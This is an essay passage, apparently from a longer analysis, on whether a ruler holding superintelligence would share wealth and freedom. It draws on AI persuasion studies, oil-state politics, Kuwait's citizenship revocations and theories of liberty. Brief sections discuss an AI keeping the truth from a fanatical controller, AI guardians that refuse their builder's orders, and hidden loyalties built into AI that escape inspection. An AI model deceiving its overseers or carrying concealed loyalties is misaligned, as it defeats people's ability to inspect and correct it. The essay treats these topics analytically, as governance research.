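If ideology was the main motive for the Holocaust, material abundance would have saved few Jews. Military security might have removed one excuse for killing them. In October 1943, Himmler told Nazi officials that he had ordered the killing of Jewish children because they would otherwise grow up to take revenge, and a victor with an invincible army would not need to fear that. But the Nazis also believed in a worldwide Jewish conspiracy, which no victory could have defeated because it did not exist.

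The two motives probably explain different deaths. Concern over food supplies explains a great deal about the deaths of Soviet prisoners but almost nothing about the murder of the Jews of Rhodes. Abundance might therefore have saved millions of people without preventing the core of the Holocaust.

### Could an honest AI change a zealot's mind?

Hitler was wrong about both farming and the Jews, so there may be some hope in giving a ruler better advice. A victor with superintelligence would have a better adviser than any earlier ruler had. If his cruelty depends on false beliefs, the AI could correct them, much as Bayesian Investor hopes it would tell a ruler the truth about his harvests.

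Some evidence suggests that AI can do this. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, more than 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's arguments with facts. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Althaus and co-authors cite the result as a reason for optimism.

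In the experiment, Costello and his colleagues told the AI to argue against the participants' beliefs, but a victor gives the instructions himself and can forbid the AI to contradict his religion or his party. An AI that is aligned in the narrow sense will comply. Most participants also had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas a ruler who has killed for his beliefs would have to accept that he killed for nothing.

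The fanaticism study gives the example of an imaginary theocrat who gains control of superintelligence in 2040. He has overseen thousands of executions and has never shown much interest in evidence. If his AI acts on what he wants, it might keep the truth from him and remake the world to fit his beliefs. People have tried to make prophecies come true before. Yigal Amir assassinated Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in 1995, apparently partly for this reason.

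Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by having AI serve what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Althaus and co-authors doubt that this would work on fanatics, who may not agree that knowing more should change what they believe. A fanatic asked what sort of person he wishes he were might say a more devout one. This attitude is not confined to fanatics, since a fifth of people in one set of Western samples leaned against the idea that beliefs should follow evidence.

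The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested that a terrorist group able to build an AI that obeys it would need enough humility to let the AI improve on the group's morals. But such a group could steal the technology, and fanatical regimes have built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming humbler.

A zealot who still has rivals to defeat has some reason to heed evidence against his beliefs. Nazi Germany's rejection of "Jewish physics" helped hold back its nuclear programme, and the militant group ISIS wasted resources defending a town of little military value because of a prophecy. Rivals whose AI is free to find the truth should have an advantage over people who make theirs recite doctrine. But a zealot can let his AI find the truth about engineering while making it repeat doctrine about religion, and once he has won, no rivals remain to punish him for being wrong.

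How much honest advice could achieve also depends on the kind of belief involved. If a ruler bans a medicine because he thinks it causes cancer, a good adviser can show him that it doesn't. If he bans it because he thinks God forbids it, no clinical trial can settle the question. If he simply finds it disgusting, he may not be making a mistake, and this kind of external preference would persist even with perfect information.

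An open-minded zealot might agree to hear an AI adviser's best case against his views if someone tells him that the truth can only prove him right. This is perhaps the best chance of persuading him, and it would be better to try before he has the power to switch the adviser off. He could also use the AI to convert everyone else, in which case he would rule sincere believers and have no need to arrest anyone.

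### Generous zealots

Zeal can also make rulers generous. Many communists began by wanting to end poverty, and religious and nationalist movements often ask members to make large sacrifices for each other. Zeal drove the Protestant Dissenters' campaign against the slave trade.

A ruler who always wants another shrine may still give to others if he believes God commands charity, without asking how many shrines the money could buy. Islam requires Muslims who can afford it to give away 2.5% of their savings each year. If a victor gave 2.5% of world output each year, that would pay for everyone's $40,000 basic income once the economy was about twice the size that Bostrom and his co-authors imagined.

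Who receives a believer's money depends on what he believes. Most traditional Islamic jurists reserve the compulsory alms mainly for fellow Muslims, although voluntary charity can go to anyone. A fanatic is much stricter because he believes people outside his group are evil. He might give each of his followers a galaxy and still think it sinful to feed anyone else.

The Indian emperor Ashoka, in the third century BC, shows how a ruler's moral zeal can lead to both generosity and control. After a conquest that he said had killed 100,000 people, he declared his remorse and devoted himself to spreading righteousness. In his inscriptions, which naturally flatter him, he says that he arranged medical care for people and animals, dug wells, planted trees and urged religious groups to respect each other. The inscriptions also record limits on animal sacrifice and festivals, and a corps of officials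 who promoted good conduct. He warned the forest peoples in his territory that, despite his remorse, he still had the power to punish them.

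## Why wealth and freedom are different gifts

In the argument for a kind victor, his subjects get both wealth and freedom. The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the nearest existing test of whether wealth brings freedom, because their rulers can pay for citizens' comfort without depending much on those citizens' taxes or work. Citizens there typically get free healthcare, cheap electricity and a good chance of a government job, but they can't vote their ruler out, and some have gone to prison for criticising him.

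### States that live on rent

A *rentier state* gets much of its income from rents that foreigners pay directly to the government, usually for oil, and only a few of its people do the work that earns the money. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that such a government could do without its citizens' taxes, bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers shortened this to "no representation without taxation".

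In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross describes three ways oil might keep a country undemocratic. The government can tax people lightly, buy their support and crowd out independent groups such as business associations, so that few people demand a say in government. It can spend oil money on soldiers and police. Or the economy may grow without producing the educated, specialised workforce that has pushed for democracy elsewhere.

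Ross tested the claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared it with the country's oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and the earlier score. At Kuwait's level of reliance, where fuel exports were worth about 46% of national output, oil alone lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports did not. Oil lowered the score more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, and by 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

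Low taxes seemed to explain part of this, since the estimated effect of oil fell by 17% when Ross accounted for them. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, and ethnic tension did not explain the higher spending.

His estimate fell by about 60% when he allowed for whatever else is distinctive about the Arabian Peninsula. In a footnote, he reported that the effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways that also shape their politics. They followed countries as far back as 1800 and found no general tendency for oil to prevent democracy.

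Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied with the same data. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate. They attribute the change to government takeovers of oil industries in the 1970s. Before then, most of the profits had gone to foreign companies. On this account, oil strengthened rulers only once they controlled the income from it, as a victor would control the income from AI.

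Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Smith and Waldner think any such curse is largely confined to the Arabian monarchies and that oil may have helped some new democracies elsewhere. They also suspect survivorship bias, because without oil, the tiny Gulf states might not exist as separate countries. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect on civil liberties or political rights. But Ross (2015), after reviewing hundreds of studies, concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

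If the sceptics are right, oil wealth does not make rulers more repressive than they would otherwise have been, which is some comfort to those who think a victor would be kind. But decades of wealth have not been enough to make the Gulf monarchies free.

### Homes and handcuffs

A rich ruler can increase both generosity and repression within a few weeks, as Saudi Arabia's king did in 2011. Protesters had just forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. In February and March, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of new spending over several years, equal to roughly a fifth of one year's national output. The spending included 500,000 homes, unemployment benefits, higher public-sector pay and 60,000 jobs in the security forces.

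Meanwhile, the Interior Ministry banned demonstrations. Activists had called for a protest on 11 March, and police filled the centre of Riyadh that day. Khaled al-Johani, a teacher, turned up almost alone and told foreign journalists that he wanted freedom and democracy. The police arrested him, and he spent more than a year in detention. By late April, Human Rights Watch had counted more than 160 arrests of peaceful dissidents.

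Alexander could reply that the king arrested al-Johani, a lone teacher, out of fear, and that a secure ruler would have had no reason to. But fear also seems to have prompted much of the king's spending, so a secure ruler might not have promised homes to 500,000 families either.

Gulf generosity also depends on who counts as one of the ruler's people. About 3 million of Kuwait's 4.5 million residents are not citizens. Most are migrant workers or their families, and they don't receive citizens' benefits. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer. In the strictest versions, the employer could also stop the migrant from changing jobs or leaving the country. Some governments have relaxed these rules. Qatar, for example, has let most workers change jobs without their employer's permission since 2020.

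Automation would remove one reason for treating migrants this way, citizens' demand for cheap cooks, cleaners and builders. It would also remove the reason for letting migrants in. Many accept harsh conditions because they earn more in the Gulf than at home, and a ruler with robots could choose not to admit them. Kuwait shows that a ruler can be lavish towards "everyone" while counting only a third of the people living there. But including all 3 million migrants in its welfare system would be very expensive, so their exclusion doesn't show what its rulers would do if including them were nearly free.

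### Who counts as a Kuwaiti

Since 2024, Kuwait has also been reducing that third. Basir (2026), in *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees*, reports that 71,059 people lost their citizenship between March 2024 and April 2026, not counting wives and descendants who lost theirs as a result. That is nearly 5% of the country's 1.5 million citizens. Analysts think as many as 20% could eventually be affected.

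Kuwait has continued to withdraw citizenship. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reported that 2,192 people lost theirs in a single round in June, after almost 50,000 in 2025. On 5 October, The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reported another round, which included the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar.

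The government says it is reviewing everyone's files. Kuwait forbids unauthorised dual nationality, and some people obtained citizenship with forged documents, which is grounds for revoking it in many democracies too. But Kuwaiti law also allows the state to withdraw citizenship for acts against its "supreme interests". The June decrees gave no specific legal grounds, and neither did the December 2025 order that removed the citizenship of Tariq Al Suwaidan, a well-known preacher.

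Many of those affected had followed the rules. Kuwait used to let foreign women become citizens by marrying Kuwaiti men, and 38,505 did so between 1993 and 2020, according to official figures. The government has abolished this route and is revoking citizenship that wives received as far back as 1987. A woman could therefore lose a nationality she had held for more than thirty years.

Money may be part of the explanation, because every citizen is expensive to support. A victor with almost unlimited wealth wouldn't have that motive. But saving money doesn't seem to have been the whole aim, because the authorities promised to let women who had gained citizenship through marriage keep their social benefits even if they lost their passports and political rights.

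Kuwait's parliament was unusually strong for the Gulf. Its elected members could question ministers and sometimes force them out. In May 2024, the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The campaign of withdrawals had begun two months earlier, so the suspension did not cause it, but most of the withdrawals have happened since, with no elected body able to stop them.

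### What Norway had before the oil

Norway is the standard example of an oil producer that stayed free. It found its first large field in 1969 and now has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per resident. Its governments still lose elections, and its newspapers criticise them freely.

VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* gives the usual explanation for Norway's success with oil wealth, which is that the country was a full democracy long before it discovered oil. Politicians who already had to answer to voters, courts and newspapers could not easily use the oil money to stay in power. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy*, also credit the difficulty of drilling at sea, which encouraged productive industry rather than a scramble for profits.

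Other differences could matter too. By Ross's figures, Norway's fuel exports were about 13% of output in 1995, compared with 46% for Kuwait. Norway was also already fairly rich, so its government needed the money less. *Avoiding the resource curse?* questions whether anyone can yet say that Norway has escaped the curse, since it still relies on oil and gas.

We can't tell from a single country which of these mattered most, but Brazil offers a better-controlled comparison. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied about 950 municipalities. A national formula divides offshore oil royalties among them according to the shape of the coast, population, and the location and price of the oil. Mayors control none of these, so a large payment is mostly luck. The windfalls helped incumbents get re-elected, particularly where local institutions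 were weak. In those places, mayors hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns.

The municipalities are all in one country, so religion or colonial history is less likely to explain the result than it is to explain the gap between Norway and Kuwait. The study therefore supports the view that existing institutions affect what rulers do with a windfall. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's recent oil boom has not transformed its politics as the resource curse theory predicts, although the boom is only a few years old.

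Norway's example is less reassuring about AI than it looks. After Norway found oil in 1969, its ministers still needed voters, taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers. Oil funded part of the budget, but the same people could still remove the government. An unchecked victor is by definition no longer constrained by the country's institutions. If a Norwegian prime minister became one, the constitution would protect people only as long as she and her colleagues believed in it, because nobody could enforce it against them. That belief might last a long time, which is a good reason to prefer a victor from such a country.

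### From oil to intelligence

The *intelligence curse* argument extends rentier-state theory to AI. It holds that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people make them money and can threaten their power. Governments pay for schools and roads partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI does all the work, a government can live on taxes from AI companies, and teaching a child brings it no financial return. Parents may still prefer a human teacher, but they can't pay one once they have no income.

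Proponents expect this to be worse than the curse of oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives some rulers a reason to develop their people's skills, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also need human guards and officials, whom AI could replace. The proposed remedies are to build institutions that can be trusted with the wealth before it arrives, or to develop AI in ways that keep human work valuable.

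This argument is compatible with the claim that a victor would be generous, though the two seem to conflict. The intelligence curse implies that a ruler would gain nothing by feeding people, but he would also lose almost nothing if the argument from cheap generosity holds. If both are right, whether he feeds them depends on the third premise, goodwill.

People can fare very differently under two rulers in that position, as they did in Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, there were still 109 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2010, and most of the population remained extremely poor while a small circle around the president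 kept the oil money.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that the threat of revolt explains much of this kind of difference. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he faced a left-wing rebellion in the south, and public services were a way to win people over. Rulers who face no such threat can safely ignore the poor.

The comparison with a victor fails here because even the safest oil monarch can lose his throne. Fear of losing it gives him a reason to jail people and also a reason to house them. An unchecked victor would have neither reason, so we can't infer from the Gulf whether he would be kinder or crueller than its rulers. The Gulf's example only gives us reason not to assume that welfare would continue without that fear.

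### The liberal despot and the kindly master

Suppose the victor does have goodwill. He gives everyone a comfortable income and lets them speak, worship, travel and love as they like. He forbids only revolt, and he does not intend to change his mind. Philosophers disagree about whether his subjects are free.

Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of personal freedom. He distinguished how much a government interferes with someone from who governs. *Negative liberty*, the area in which a person can act without others getting in the way, depends on the amount of interference, so a democracy can reduce it by passing intrusive laws. Berlin mentioned the Prussia of Frederick the Great, where he thought people with original ideas suffered less persecution than in many democracies.

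On this view, the victor bans revolt but leaves people thousands of other choices. If revolt would fail anyway, the ban takes away little that anyone could have achieved.

Philip Pettit thinks this leaves out something essential. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he pleases, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this *domination*, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if that person never uses it. A dominated person has reason to watch his master's moods, keep quiet about some things and laugh at his jokes.

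Pettit thinks a powerful government dominates people only if they don't control it. A state that taxes people under rules they jointly control interferes with them but doesn't dominate them. The victor's subjects don't control his power, so on Pettit's view he can't make them free while he remains unchecked, however kind he is.

Pettit later tried to show that Berlin's own reasoning leads to this conclusion. Berlin denied that a prisoner who wants to leave his cell could become free by training himself to want to stay, because the door would still be locked. Pettit argues that if the prisoner can't free himself by changing his wishes, he can't free himself by flattering the guard into unlocking the door either, because freedom requires that nobody can lock it at will.

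An obvious objection is that only one of the two prisoners, the flatterer, can walk out. Matthew Kramer, who defends a view closer to Berlin's, imagines a gentle giant who is strong enough to rule a whole community but hates the idea and lives alone in the hills. Kramer thinks it is absurd to call the villagers unfree just because the giant could come down. If he is almost certain never to interfere, they have nearly all the freedom they would have without him.

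The disagreement narrows if the freedom has to last. If there is a 1% chance each year that the victor or a successor takes it back, the chance of losing it within 50 years is about 39%. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance reaches 63% over a thousand years, and people with the medicine this scenario imagines could live that long. So someone who cares only about actual interference should still worry a great deal about unchecked power.

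Prussia is a good example. Immanuel Kant praised Frederick's tolerance in 1784. Frederick died two years later, and his nephew tightened religious censorship. In 1794, the new king reprimanded Kant for his writings on religion and threatened him with unpleasant consequences if he continued. Kant, who lived in the same city throughout, promised to stop and began again only after that king died in 1797.

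Some kinds of wealth are harder to withdraw than a permission, which lasts only as long as the ruler keeps granting it. A vaccine keeps working after the ruler who paid for it changes his mind, and nobody can take back an education. This is one reason why freedom is a harder gift to give than medicine. A monthly income from the victor's robots, however, is more like a permission, because the victor can stop it.

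Kuwait's campaign has a similar effect on people who have lost nothing. Officials say the review leaves "no one exempt". Most Kuwaitis will probably keep their citizenship, but they have reason to check for their names each time the official gazette publishes a list.

The victor's kindness still has value if Pettit is right. Most people would much rather have a kindly master than a cruel one, and many might prefer being rich under a gentle master to being poor in a free country. Alexander could agree that this is domination and say that the harm is small compared with the benefits of abundance. The size of that harm depends on how secure the kindness is and how much people mind needing someone else's permission to live as they do.

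### Speech that can change nothing

Frederick the Great is often said to have described a bargain with his people in which they say what they like and he does what he likes. The victor would lose nothing by offering the same terms, since no speech could remove him from power.

The playwright Gotthold Lessing, who had lived in Berlin, complained in 1769 that the city's famous freedom amounted to the freedom to make as many jokes about religion as one wished. He thought anyone who spoke up there for the rights of subjects would soon find out how unfree the country was.

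Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found a more recent version of the bargain in Chinese censorship. They collected social media posts before censors could remove them and checked which ones later disappeared. Posts that harshly criticised the government were not much more likely to disappear than others, while posts about events that might bring people together in the streets often did. The government seems to have worried less about criticism than about people acting together. That tolerance of criticism didn't last, and Chinese censorship has since become stricter.

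Most speech would keep its value under a victor who tolerated it. People talk mainly to each other, about their families, work, religion and sport. They could still make scientific discoveries, convert their neighbours or write novels that mocked the victor. Dissidents would also be much better off if the victor ignored them instead of imprisoning them.

Speech would lose its power to force a ruler to act. Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. He explained that newspapers tell the government that people are hungry, and elections make it afraid to ignore them. A victor's AI could inform him about hunger better than any newspaper, but nothing would make him afraid to ignore it. That might not matter if he already cared about the hungry.

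When free speech is threatened in a democracy, people can use it to defend it, because a government that censors its critics may lose votes at the next election. Under an unchecked victor, people could protest against the first new restriction, but he could impose it anyway.

### Can a victor tie his own hands?

A victor who understood these worries might try to guarantee his subjects' freedom. He might want sincere admiration, distrust the person he will be in 300 years, or fear what his heir will do. But his promise wouldn't guarantee their freedom, because he could break it without consequences.

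Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this problem central to economic history in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). English kings in the seventeenth century often borrowed money and failed to repay it on time, so people were reluctant to lend to them. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates fell from 14% in the early 1690s to around half that by the end of the decade. North and Weingast argue that the Crown could borrow more because it had less power to cheat. (Other historians think rates stayed high for longer and that war and taxes explain much of the pattern.)

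The Crown accepted limits because it needed money and because Parliament had removed two kings within forty years. An unchecked victor doesn't need to borrow from anyone, and nobody can remove him. He might accept limits out of conviction, but someone would still have to be able to enforce them.

In Chile, unusually, a dictator's own rules helped remove him from power. The constitution that Augusto Pinochet's regime introduced in 1980 required a vote in 1988 on whether he should stay for another eight years, and about 56% of voters said no. That night he reportedly asked the other commanders for emergency powers, and they refused, led by the head of the air force. The rules held because men with their own planes and troops chose to uphold them, whereas an army of obedient machines would have had no one in it who could refuse him.

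AI might be able to replace the human guardians of people's rights. Before he dies or changes his mind, the victor could build systems that enforce a charter of rights and refuse any order that violates it, including his own. These systems could be better guardians than humans because they don't retire, take bribes or fear for their families. The same system could also protect both a village on Earth and a settlement near another star. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for an extremely long time, because digital systems can store exact copies and correct errors. A charter enforced this way might last longer than any constitution in history, and it would not depend on each of the victor's heirs being kind.

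But somebody has to build and maintain the guardians. If the victor keeps the ability to retrain them, the charter is only a promise. If he really gives that ability up, there is something he can't overrule, so he is no longer unchecked. The AI is also no longer aligned in the narrow sense of doing whatever its controller wants. To bind himself, then, the victor has to give up unchecked power. He could do that, as rulers have occasionally abdicated, but it takes much more than the slight goodwill needed to feed everyone.

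A charter that nobody can change has its own dangers. Its author might forget to protect digital minds, or define revolt so broadly that it covers a strike. If he allows amendments, whoever controls them inherits much of his power. He could divide that control among nine people and require five to agree. If each had an independent 10% chance of becoming corrupt, the chance of five or more becoming corrupt would be only about 0.09%. But the risks would not be independent if he had chosen all nine, or if one persuasive AI advised them all.

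His subjects would also need a way to know that he had kept no secret means of control. A company's engineers might build a hidden loyalty into an AI that outside inspectors fail to detect, and a victor could do the same with the systems that are supposed to restrain him. Inspectors would have the best chance of detecting a hidden loyalty if they had their own AI, access to the hardware and the power to halt the project. They are most likely to have these before anyone has won.
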